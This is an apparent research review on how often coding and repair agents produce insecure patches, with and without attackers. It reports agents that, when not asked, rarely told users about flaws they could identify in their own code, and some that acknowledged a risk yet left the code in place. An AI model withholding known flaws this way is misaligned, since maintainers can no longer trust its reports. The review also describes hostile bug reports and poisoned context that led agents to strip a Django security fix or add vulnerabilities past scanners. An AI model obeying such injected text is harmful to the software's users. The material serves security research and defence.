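# Insecure code from coding agents and automated patching tools under attack, and how often it occurs with and without an attacker

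## Coding agents, patching tools and how studies count insecure code

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read, edit, run and test code over many steps. Given a bug report, it can look for the fault in a project's files, change the code, run the tests and return a patch, a set of edits that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. Researchers call this task automated program repair (APR), and they call an agent that does it a repair agent. The program around the model, called the scaffold, supplies its tools and instructions. SWE-agent and OpenHands are two scaffolds that recur in the research, and mini-SWE-agent is a stripped-down version of SWE-agent with about a hundred lines of Python. Each scaffold can work with models from different companies, so studies report results for a scaffold and model together, such as SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.

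Bug reports on open-source projects often come from people the maintainers have never met. If a project passes these reports to a coding agent, strangers can influence the code it ships. Several research groups have measured what happens when a report is written in bad faith. They are most interested in correct but vulnerable patches, which fix the reported bug and pass the project's tests but add a security flaw. Agents also write insecure code without an attacker, so a rate measured under attack is hard to interpret without the clean rate, which is how often the same kind of flaw appears when the input is untouched.

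### From bug report to merged patch

A stranger might report that a function in a web library crashes on an empty file. The report is an issue, a post on the project's public page, and on many projects anyone with an account can write one. Issues and the comments under them are the widest opening for outsiders to get text to a coding agent. GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents describes what happens next on GitHub, which hosts a large part of the world's open-source code. The system combines the issue with other relevant context into a prompt and sends it to a language model. The agent then creates a branch (a separate line of the code that leaves the main version alone), makes its edits, runs tests on a temporary machine and opens a pull request, a formal proposal to merge the branch. If someone comments on the pull request, the agent can revise its work.

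Text written by outsiders can also reach the agent after it has read the issue. The agent opens source files, comments, documentation and configuration to find the fault. Maintainers control those files, but outsiders wrote some of them, as earlier contributions or in packages the project depends on. When the agent runs the code, the error messages and test output may repeat text from any of these places. GitHub's agent can also draw on outside services such as Slack, Jira and Microsoft Teams. Researchers call any of this material poisoned context if an attacker altered it before the agent read it. They call it prompt injection when the model follows text in the material as if it were an instruction from the user.

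*Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a more automated pipeline. One filter screens each report for malicious content, and a second judges whether the report suits automated repair. The agent then tries to reproduce the bug in an isolated test environment, writes a candidate patch and submits it to continuous integration (CI), the service that builds and tests every proposed change. If the tests pass, the system opens a pull request automatically. A second model may review the change, a scanner may check it for known kinds of flaw, and a person may or may not look closely. The researchers followed one hostile report through this pipeline. It described an earlier security fix in Django, a widely used web framework, as breaking legitimate pages. Both filters let the report through, the agent removed the fix, and neither the automated reviewer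 nor the scanner flagged the change.

Commercial products add more safeguards. GitHub's agent responds only to users with write access to a project's code, and it can push only to its own branch. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that the agent ignores comments from anyone else, and that the person who requested a pull request cannot also approve it. These rules limit who can start the agent, but they do less to limit whose text it reads, because a maintainer can assign it an issue written by a stranger. GitHub evidently has this case in mind, since its system strips hidden characters that could conceal instructions in an issue or comment, but this filter would not remove visible text that sounds reasonable.

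GitHub's Copilot coding agent runs automatic checks on its code before a person decides whether to merge it. In October 2025, GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) announced that the agent would scan its new code for vulnerabilities, compare added packages with a database of known flaws, and look for passwords or keys left in the code. A model also reviews the code, and the agent tries to fix any problems these checks find before it finishes the pull request. Since August 2026, GitHub (2026) has also offered automatic model reviews of pull requests written by bots, including its own agent. The company still tells customers that generated code may be insecure and that they should review it before merging.

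### Harm to the code and harm to the machine

An attacker who can put text in front of an agent might try to misuse it immediately, by getting it to leak a password or run a command on the computer where it works. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes weaknesses of this sort in a popular code editor, which could have exposed access tokens and private files or let an attacker run arbitrary code without the user's confirmation. The attacker might instead want the agent to write a flaw into the project that later reaches users with the software. Only this second harm is covered here.

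The distinction matters because the best-developed protections address the first harm. A temporary machine behind a firewall limits what a misled agent can steal or break during its session, but the patch remains after the machine is gone, and the isolation does nothing to make that code safer. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), on the security design of its automated workflows, assumes that an agent will try to do things it should not. One of the design's four principles is to stage and vet everything the agent writes, which is at least aimed at the output as well as the machine.

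Not every study separates the two. The 51 hostile reports in Przymus and colleagues' study target three assets, which are the source code, the CI environment, and the maintainers' time and computing power. Thirteen reports were meant only to waste effort. Ten aimed to add code to the project's tests that would leak secrets or make remote calls when CI ran them. These ten are borderline cases, because the harmful code is in the patch but the damage happens on the test server. The other 28 concern flaws in the project itself. Because the study's overall success figure combines all three groups, it is not a rate of insecure code in the sense used here.

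### What the attacker can and cannot do

Studies of bug reports use much the same threat model, or statement of what the attacker can do. The attacker can post or edit the text of an issue but cannot change the model, the scaffold, the project's code, the tests or the pipeline, or choose which patch comes out. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the attacker does not know which agent the project uses but may read the project's public code and earlier issues.

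Smaller differences in the assumptions can change the results. Peng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, allow the attacker a single submission because they reason that a series of odd reports would attract attention. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, let the attacker query the agent and see the patches it produces. This attacker is stronger, so a higher success rate is weaker evidence of what a stranger without that access could do. Studies of poisoned context instead assume that someone has altered a file or tool output that the agent will read.

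The assumption easiest to challenge is about what happens after the agent finishes. Chen and colleagues assume that the project merges automatically once the tests pass, or that its reviewer is careless. In support, they cite projects that merge automatically and earlier research on maintainers who approve changes with little review when time is short. Trad and colleagues assume only that a passing patch may count as a successful repair or go forward to review. Neither assumption fits a project that follows GitHub's advice and has a competent person read every change. All of these experiments used benchmark tasks or isolated copies of projects, with no maintainer deciding whether to merge. Their rates therefore describe patches as the agent submits them. The share that would end up in released software is lower, but the experiments did not measure by how much.

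### SWE-bench, the common test bed

Most of the attack studies take their bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that developers had merged, that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, and that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and a codebase that averages 438,000 lines. The developers' own fixes touch about 33 lines. A patch counts as correct if it applies cleanly and passes all the associated tests, including a median of 51 that check whether existing behaviour still works.

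Two subsets of SWE-bench matter for the attack studies. SWE-bench Lite has 300 relatively self-contained bug fixes. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) reports that SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that professional developers vetted, with three annotations for each. OpenAI commissioned the vetting because some of the original tasks had vague descriptions or misleading tests.

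SWE-bench is no longer a useful measure of ability. The best model in the original paper solved 1.96% of the issues, and by early 2026 the top score on Verified was 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company dropped it because models had seen some of the solutions in training, and because an audit of tasks that models often failed found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct patches. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists harder successors such as SWE-bench Pro.

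These defects matter less for a study of insecure patches than for a measure of how many tasks a model solves. A model that has memorized the original fix will produce more correct patches than it would for a new bug, while a faulty test lowers the count by rejecting some good patches. Neither has an obvious effect on the share of correct patches that contain a security flaw.

A more serious limit is that developers wrote the tests to confirm that the software does its job, and a test covers only the inputs its author thought of. If a patch behaves dangerously only on other inputs, every test still passes. Chen and colleagues build their case on this gap, which is why patches in the results can so easily pass all tests and still be unsafe.

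### Naming flaws and finding them

Studies label flaws with numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software weakness that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Three of its entries give an idea of the range:

- CWE-89, SQL injection. A website builds a database query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into the name box. A visitor who types a piece of query language instead of a name may be able to read or change other people's records.
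- CWE-79, cross-site scripting. A profile page displays a member's text exactly as written, so a script hidden in the text runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page.
- CWE-538, sensitive information in an accessible file. A program writes users' passwords into its log, where anyone with permission to read the log finds them.

Peng and colleagues tested these three together with CWE-94, code injection, where a program runs text from outside as if it were part of its own code. Chen and colleagues worked mainly with CWE-78, in which an outsider's input ends up inside a command to the operating system. Trad and colleagues list command execution, unsafe loading of stored data, writing files to places the attacker chooses, exhausting a system's resources, and weak hashing (outdated methods of scrambling sensitive values). A success rate counts all of these equally, even though an attacker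 must still get at the log to exploit a password in it, while command execution can give an attacker control of the whole machine. SWE-bench also limits which flaws can be tested, because it is all Python and therefore, as Peng and colleagues point out, excludes the memory errors typical of C and C++.

Studies differ in how they decide whether a patch contains the flaw. Some use a static analyser, a tool that searches code for known patterns of weakness without running it, usually CodeQL, Semgrep or Bandit. Chen and colleagues used Bandit but counted a flaw only if other code called the function containing it, since a function nobody calls does no harm. Peng and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-Coder, as the judge. They gave it the official CWE definition and the patch, and told it to report only weaknesses present in the code after the change. Qwen3-Coder was also one of the four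 models under test, which is not ideal, and any mistakes it makes as a judge carry over into the published rates.

Trad and colleagues wrote a separate check for each type of flaw. Each check required a patch to take in the attacker's input, contain the dangerous operation and connect both to the repaired code. They then ran patches in an isolated container with controlled inputs and watched for a harmless marker to confirm that the flaw could be triggered. Przymus and colleagues had a security researcher and a penetration tester read every patch. This is feasible for 51 patches, but would take a great deal of work for the 750 hostile reports of Trad and colleagues, each tried on three models.

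These tools also serve as defences, so a scanner that one study uses to count insecure code may be the defence that another study tests. Trad and colleagues found that Bandit flagged only 10.4% to 13.2% of the patches in which their attack had succeeded, so a study that relied on Bandit alone for those kinds of flaw would have missed most of them.

### The measures

Suppose a study makes N attempts, each giving one hostile report to one agent. Let F be the number of patches that pass the tests, I the number that contain a working version of the intended flaw, and S the number that do both. Five measures cover nearly everything in the literature, although studies name them differently.

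| Measure | How to compute it | Peng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Trad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix rate | F / N | Pass@1 | Pass@1 | Fix Rate |
| Injection rate | I / N | – | ASR | Injection Success Rate |
| Attack success rate | S / N | ASR | – | ASR |
| Share of correct patches that are vulnerable | S / F | FCV Rate | Correct ASR | – |
| Exploit rate | patches whose flaw was triggered when the code ran / all patches | – | Patch Exploit Rate | – |

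All three papers use "ASR" to mean attack success rate, but they count successes differently. Chen and colleagues count every patch that contains a flaw, whether or not it fixes the bug. Przymus and colleagues count a patch if it does what the attacker wanted, in the opinion of the two experts, even if it fails the tests.

The measures are tied together by simple arithmetic. Attack success rate equals fix rate multiplied by the share of correct patches that are vulnerable, because S/N = F/N × S/F. One result from Peng and colleagues shows how this works in practice. They drew 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified and gave them, unaltered, to SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4, which solved 71. They then attacked those 71, aiming for CWE-538, the flaw that exposes sensitive information. Of the resulting patches, 91.5% were correct, and 61.5% of the correct ones were vulnerable:

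0.915 × 0.615 = 0.563, or 56.3%.

About 65 of the 71 patches fixed the bug, and about 40 of those 65 also contained the flaw, which is 56.3% of all 71. The attack may not have caused the agent to fail on the six issues it had solved before, since the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

The choice of denominator deserves attention. Peng and colleagues attacked only issues that the agent could already solve, so that an inability to fix the bug would not pass for resistance to the attack. This is reasonable, but it raises the figure. Set against all 100 issues originally drawn, the same 40 patches make 40%. The sample is small too, and with 71 attempts chance alone leaves a margin of about 12 percentage points either way. Neither point threatens the comparison with the clean rate. For the same agent, model and flaw, the judge found a problem in 1.4% of correct patches when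 the issue was untouched, which is one patch in 71. (Another table in the paper gives 0.9% for all four types of flaw together, which does not fit with that number, but both are tiny beside 56.3%.)

The benchmark by Trad and colleagues involves another kind of selection. They kept a hostile report only if it had already worked against a separate model, which they left out of the evaluation. Their rates therefore describe reports already known to work on one model, and an attacker's first attempt would presumably succeed less often.

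The rate of insecure code can vary widely with the measure, even within one run. With GPT-5 mini as the model, Trad and colleagues report a fix rate of 63.5%, an injection rate of 81.7% and an attack success rate of 52.5%, which is the share of attempts that both fixed the bug and added the flaw. Dividing the attack success rate by the fix rate shows that about 83% of correct patches were vulnerable. If fixing the bug and adding the flaw were independent, both would be expected in 0.635 × 0.817, or about 52%, of attempts, which almost exactly matches the reported rate. The other two models in the study show the same pattern. A patch with the flaw was thus about as likely to pass the tests as a patch without it, so the test results were almost no help in detecting the flaw.

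The gap between the measures is widest for weak agents. The highest figure in the paper by Chen and colleagues is for mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, where 91% of correct patches were vulnerable. That pair fixed only 11% of the bugs under attack, so about 10% of its attempts ended in a correct but vulnerable patch. With Claude 4 Sonnet in the same scaffold, 78% of correct patches were vulnerable, but the agent fixed 48% of the bugs, so about 37% of its attempts ended in such a patch. The stronger model therefore looks safer when measured by correct patches but more dangerous when measured by all attempts. For a project that merges whatever passes its tests, the share of all attempts is the better guide.

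The exploit rate requires the strongest evidence, since someone has to run the patched program and trigger the flaw. Chen and colleagues did so with inputs they had prepared by hand, and counted an exploit as successful if it carried out a harmless action. For mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Bandit and the calling condition marked 77% of patches as vulnerable, while the prepared inputs triggered the flaw in 13%. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 79% and 49%. Chen and colleagues call the lower numbers a minimum, because agents write patches in unpredictable ways and a different input may trigger a flaw that the first one did not. That is reasonable, though some of the difference could also come from flaws that look dangerous in the code but cannot be reached in practice. The true rate of usable flaws lies between the two figures, which is a very wide range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

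## Insecure code written when no one is attacking

Researchers have documented insecure code from AI models since the first commercial coding tools. Pearce and colleagues (2022) found security flaws in about 40% of the programs written by GitHub Copilot, which then only completed code that a programmer had started. They chose tasks that invited particular mistakes, so the figure does not estimate how often flaws occur in everyday programming. Springer Nature Communities' *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* adds that the prompts in early studies often contained partly vulnerable code, which probably inflated the results.

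For most benchmarks, researchers still choose a flaw, write a task that a programmer could complete safely or unsafely, and don't mention security in the request. The main improvement is that many benchmarks now test whether the program works and then run an attack against it, while earlier ones only searched the code for suspicious patterns.

### Benchmarks built around a known flaw

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of the research organization The Weather Report published *Capability Without Security*, a test of four models on 200 coding tasks. The models were Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Checkmarx, which sells security software, paid for the study but says it had no influence on the design or conclusions. The tasks came from two existing benchmarks, CyberSecEval and SusVibes. CyberSecEval consists of short snippets. In SusVibes, the agent works inside a real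 open-source project on a task derived from a vulnerability that the project's developers later fixed.

*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 83% to 95% of the answers worked, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation of models. Only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the intended flaw. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* page gives the same 24% to 36% as a share of the working code rather than all answers. This difference matters little because most answers worked. According to Lagonsin, two-thirds to three-quarters of the working answers contained the flaw.

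The SusVibes benchmark could make models look safer than they are. The security company Endor Labs found that Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, had read a corrected copy of the code left in the project's folders. If any agent in Kabanov's runs did the same, his security rates are too high. The benchmark's developers have since released a stronger dataset.

A larger test had worse results. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, made 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. They removed the code that contained each vulnerability and had agents rewrite it at three scales: the affected function, the whole file, or a large part of the project. The specification described what the code should do but did not mention security. Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4%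 to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of working and secure code. By these rates, 72% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions still had the flaw, as did about 75% of those from Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

An agent can work carefully and still write insecure code, as one attempt by Kimi-K3 shows. Asked to write the part of a program that imports data from uploaded archives, it read eleven files for context, compiled the project, wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug they revealed. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But the code read the uploaded text with a parser setting that lets the file's author create arbitrary objects inside the program, and it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the restricted setting and passed.

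The share of attempts that were both working and secure ranged from 34.3% for memory safety to 0.7% for information exposure. Agents did best on memory safety because careful code tends to check lengths and bounds anyway. To avoid information exposure, a programmer has to decide which data a reply should withhold, and the specification gave no guidance on this.

Other benchmarks produce much lower rates. In BaxBench, a model writes the complete server side of a web application, called a backend, and testers then attack it. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three runs of 28 tasks each in which the model received no security reminder. Between 23 and 26 of the backends worked in each run, and attacks succeeded against 25% to 35% of those. The runs are small, but their rates are well below the roughly one half that *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de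 Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites from the original BaxBench tests.

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven families on CWEval, with 100 attempts at each of 119 tasks. In each task, the model completes a single function. Among the newest flagship models, the share of attempts that worked but had the security flaw being tested for ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

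| Benchmark | Source | What the model writes | Working | Working and free of the flaw | Flawed share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval and SusVibes | Kabanov, via Lagonsin | Snippets; changes to real projects | 83–95% | 24–36% | About 67–75% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Wu and colleagues | Functions, files or large parts of real projects | 74–91% | 16–25% | About 72–76% (four of six models) |
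| BaxBench | *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* | Web backends | 82–93% | 57–64% | 25–35% |
| CWEval | Santos de Moura and colleagues | Single functions | 94% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 66% | 30% |

Researchers disagree about whether newer models are safer. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the newest release in every family wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first release they tested. Progress was uneven, and OpenAI's newest models did worse than GPT-4o on out-of-bounds reads, a memory error in which a program reads past the end of its data. The security company Veracode sees almost no change. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) found secure code in 55% of tasks, and its summer report, *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026), in about 56%. Both figures are averages over strong and weak models, and GPT-5.5 alone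 reached 68%. Veracode also relies on its own static analyser and, as The Next Web (2026) points out, tests models without an agent or a reviewer. Comparing successive releases of the same family is a better way to measure progress, and that comparison shows some improvement.

Reminding a model about security helps, though estimates of the gain vary widely. In Kabanov's study, an instruction to follow good security practice added 1 to 8 percentage points on tasks in real projects. Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, and gained 15 to 21 points with three models but only 1 point with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, was a working and secure solution on 46.2% of tasks. Kabanov did better by having the model list possible attacks before it wrote the code and review the code afterwards, which raised the share of working and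 secure answers to between 47% and 56% but took four to five times as much compute.

### Why ordinary work has a lower rate

A benchmark task built around a known flaw measures how often an agent makes a mistake when there is a specific mistake to make. Much ordinary programming offers no such opening. An agent that rewords an error message or changes the layout of a page is unlikely to add an SQL injection, however poor its grasp of security. The overall rate is the product of two numbers:

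share of tasks with flaw = share of tasks that offer an opening × share of those in which the agent writes the flaw.

Benchmark designers include only tasks that offer an opening for a flaw, so a benchmark's failure rate can be accurate without showing how often an agent adds flaws in ordinary work. If, for example, one ordinary task in 20 offered an opening and the agent got 70% of those wrong, it would add a flaw in 3.5% of its tasks, but the benchmark would report 70%. Peng and colleagues measured a rate of 1.4% for one type of flaw in bug-fix patches written without an attacker. That rate is low partly because few of those tasks offer an opening for the flaw.

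The vulnerabilities in these benchmarks are also unusually hard to avoid. Wu and colleagues ranked most of their candidates by difficulty, based on the size of the fix and of the project, and took the hardest in each language. Human programmers had already made every one of these mistakes. When the researchers' security experts examined failed attempts, they found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. An agent writing something new has no original code to reproduce.

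The tests can also undercount insecure code. They check only for the flaws their designers had in mind, so a program rated secure in these studies may still have others.

### Deployed applications and published vulnerabilities

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined software that people had already released, rather than code written for tasks that researchers chose. They studied vibe coding, in which a user describes an application in ordinary language and leaves nearly all the programming to an agent. They collected 9,041 open-source applications with traces of Claude Code or Lovable, an online app builder. They included an application only if AI had written its first version and at least 90% of both its lines of code and its commits (saved changes). Of these applications, 984 were publicly accessible web applications, and the researchers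 randomly selected 200 of them.

Two agents, each with two sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates left 2,125 candidate flaws. Another agent checked whether an outsider's input could reach each flaw and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which reduced the number to 1,287. Two of the researchers then independently examined each one and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

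Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and the researchers rated about two-thirds of the flaws as high or critical severity. The most common type, found in 64% of the applications, was broken access control, in which an application does not properly check what a visitor may see or change. More than half of all flaws arose because the code lacked a necessary security measure that the user had apparently never asked for, such as checking input before using it.

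The 91% is a rate per application, and the applications are large. They had 0.41 flaws per 1,000 lines, or one in about 2,400 lines. Applications of up to 5,000 lines had 0.85 per 1,000, while those above 20,000 lines had 0.22. The study has no comparison group of similar applications written by human programmers, so it cannot show that agents write worse code than people. Deng and colleagues cite industry figures in which broken access control affects only 3.74% of applications, but they warn that these figures and their own differ too much in scope and method to compare directly. The study's four AI audits of every application would presumably find more flaws than a routine scan.

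The researchers also tested how often agents repeat these mistakes. For each of 70 flaws, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and gave an agent the same job again. With GPT-5.6 Terra and a short prompt, the flaw returned in 25.7% of 210 runs. A different model may partly explain why the flaw did not always return, but chance clearly plays a part, since identical runs often ended differently. Adding that the code should be ready for production cut the rate to 11.0%. A detailed technical prompt raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement.

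Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tracks publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, using CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities in particular products) and similar advisories. For each vulnerability, the researchers find the change that fixed it, trace the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them, and check that earlier change for the signature of an AI tool. A language model then judges whether the earlier change caused the vulnerability. Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the Radar linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, of which 43 were of high or critical severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives the monthly counts as 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

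These numbers do not give a rate of insecure code, because nobody knows the total amount of AI-written code. The Vibe Security Radar also misses many flaws, because it can detect only published flaws that have a public fix and come from tools that leave a signature. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it scanned had such a fix. A single project can also move the total, and five of the ten most recent entries concern one program, OpenClaw. The rise in early 2026 could reflect wider use of the tools or closer scrutiny of a few projects as easily as worse code.

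### Flaws that agents copy from existing code

Agents usually add to existing projects, and the flaws in those projects may affect the code they write. Wu and colleagues found that the agents they tested wrote code that was no less secure when rebuilding a large part of a project than when filling in one function. GPT-5.6 Sol's code was more secure when it rebuilt the larger part. The researchers suggest that the code around a small gap leads an agent towards the original mistake.

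Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this idea directly in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They gave agents identical tasks and changed only how secure the other code in the project was. They did not study code planted to mislead the agent, but they note that planting such code would exploit the same mechanism.

Their first experiment had 96 tasks, with 24 web backends in each of four programming frameworks. The agent worked either in an empty project or alongside up to five finished, unrelated applications. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each of these applications, and both versions worked equally well. The researchers then ran functional tests and attacks on the agent's code.

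With insecure neighbours, the share of correct and secure backends fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with the empty project. The drop was 4.5 points for GLM 5.3 and 2.1 for Claude Opus 5. Each agent made 288 attempts per condition, so a change this small in any one agent could be chance, but the share fell for all three. Secure neighbours raised the share by an average of 4.4 points. Neighbours whose flaws could not occur in the new application made little consistent difference. The agents were evidently copying particular patterns rather than becoming careless in general around bad code.

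The second experiment used real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the document software Ghostscript. The researchers removed a piece of code where a memory error had once occurred and had the agent write the missing code from a short description. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure and one in which it was less secure. A solution counted as a success if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old error no longer crashed it.

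This time the effect was large. The success rate averaged 35.4 points lower with insecure examples than with secure ones, and the gap for individual agents ranged from 25 to 49 points. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% to 42%. The earlier average of 3.4 points isn't directly comparable, because it compares insecure neighbours with none at all. When insecure neighbours are compared with secure ones, the gap for the backends is 7.8 points. The gap in the C and C++ projects is more than four times as wide, probably because an agent has to study the surrounding code to fill in what is missing, while it can write a separate backend without looking at the neighbours.

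Twenty pairs from five projects is a small sample, and the researchers chose cases with similar code nearby, so a 35-point loss shouldn't be expected on an average task. The direction of the effect is hard to dispute, since all five agents showed a wide gap on identical tasks. An agent also has no single rate of safe code, because the same model can write mostly safe code in one project and mostly unsafe code in another.

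Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the project's structure and style, a common request in practice, the gap in the C and C++ projects widened to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to copy bugs, or a general reminder about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32. In the backend tasks, secure neighbouring code helped less when agents got the warning than when they were told to follow the existing style. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, without getting better at telling good examples from bad ones.

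The agents could often identify flaws in their own code. Sun and colleagues asked three agents whether the vulnerable C and C++ solutions they had written contained any bugs, and the agents named the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When the researchers asked separately why the agents had written the code that way, 76.5% of the answers cited similar code elsewhere in the project with a similar flaw. These percentages come from at most 60 solutions per agent, and asking an agent about bugs prompts it to look for them. The researchers did not report how often the agents would report a bug in sound code.

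When they weren't asked that question, the agents rarely mentioned the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about it at the end of its work in 11.8% of the vulnerable solutions and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did. In Deng and colleagues' repeated jobs, the agent acknowledged the risk but left the insecure code in place in 20.7% of the runs that brought the flaw back. A separate review after the agent finishes should therefore catch some of these flaws, which is consistent with the improvement Kabanov measured when he added one.

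## Insecure patches from repair tools when no one is attacking

When a repair agent fixes an ordinary bug, its patch can add a security flaw to code that was safe before. In the largest count available, fewer than 1% of these fixes contained confirmed flaws. Fixes for known vulnerabilities go wrong far more often, and can leave part of the vulnerability open. In most studies, between a fifth and a half of the vulnerability patches that pass the usual checks are still wrong or incomplete.

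### Flaws added while fixing ordinary bugs

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) measured how often repair tools add flaws when nobody has tampered with the issue, and compared the tools with the developers who originally fixed the same bugs. They used 21,294 issues from SWE-bench: its 2,294 test tasks and about 19,000 issues from 37 Python projects that it supplies for training models.

Llama 3.3, an older open model from Meta, wrote a patch for every issue without a scaffold. The researchers gave it each issue and the files that the developers had changed, and it returned new versions of those files. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, did the same for the 2,294 test issues. For agents, the researchers used patches that were already public. These came from OpenHands and AutoCodeRover, which had run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet; SWE-agent, which had run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet; and HoneyComb.

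The researchers scanned every changed file with CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit before and after the patch, and kept a file only if at least two of the three tools raised a new warning in it. One researcher then read each remaining finding and discarded the harmless ones, such as a weak hash function that wasn't used for security or a flaw in a throwaway test script.

| Who wrote the patches | Issues | Confirmed new flaws | Issues affected | Share of issues |
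|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 135 | 131 | 0.62% (1 in 163) |
| Developers | 21,294 | 12 | 12 | 0.06% (1 in 1,775) |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 44 | 11 | 0.48% (1 in 209) |
| Llama 3.3 | 2,294 | 9 | 8 | 0.35% (1 in 287) |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 | 4 | 0.17% (1 in 574) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 3 | 0.13% (1 in 765) |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 3 | 0.13% (1 in 765) |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 | 0.09% (1 in 1,147) |
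| Developers | 2,294 | 2 | 2 | 0.09% (1 in 1,147) |

Llama 3.3 added about 11 times as many confirmed flaws as the developers did, but more than 99% of its patches had none. OpenHands added flaws on 11 of the test issues and the developers on 2, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. The counts for the other three agents and GPT-5.4 nano were too close to the developers' to show a real difference.

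These rates are shares of all attempts, whether or not the patch fixed the bug, and the four agents resolved only 22% to 34% of the test issues. The models behind them are now old, so a current agent could do better or worse. Still, the rates are much lower than those from benchmarks built around a known flaw, and lower than the 1.4% clean rate of Peng and colleagues.

The flaws Llama 3.3 added were usually command injection (79 cases) or eval injection (39), a form of code injection. Some of its patches replaced a safe part of the project with something simpler. For example, one issue asked for stronger password hashing in a project that already used Argon2, which is deliberately slow to make passwords harder to guess. The natural fix was to upgrade Argon2, but Llama 3.3 wrote its own hasher with the much faster SHA-256 and added a password check that relied on MD5, an outdated method.

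OpenHands did something similar in Django. The issue described a validation step that produced faulty database queries, and the developers fixed it by removing the sorting instruction that caused the error. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's query builder and assembled the query as text, inserting field names directly. This solved the reported problem but made SQL injection possible.

Three issues account for 35 of the 44 flaws from OpenHands, and its patch for one of them ran to more than 500,000 lines. The scanners originally flagged 195 findings in OpenHands patches, but 75 were in packages and tool files that the agent had left in the project, and another 47 were in tests or in scripts it had written to reproduce the bug. The number of affected issues is therefore a much better guide here than a count of flaws per agent, which would be misleading.

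### What the strict filter misses

Requiring two of the three tools to agree removes many false alarms but also misses some real flaws. Sajadi and colleagues examined 60 warnings raised by only one tool, 20 from each tool, and found that six pointed to insecure code that the patch had added. Four of the six were in patches by developers and two were in patches by AI.

This could matter a good deal for the comparison with developers. Before the vote, the scanners had raised 1,440 new warnings on Llama 3.3's patches and 1,398 on the developers'. If one in ten of the discarded warnings was real in both groups, as in the sample, Llama 3.3 would have about 260 flaws and the developers about 150, a ratio of less than two to one. The tool-by-tool counts in the paper add up to different totals, which give a ratio of a little over two. The researchers warn against using such a small sample to estimate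 what the filter missed, and the sample was not drawn in proportion to the number of warnings from each tool. The calculation is therefore only an illustration, but it shows that the elevenfold gap depends on the filter.

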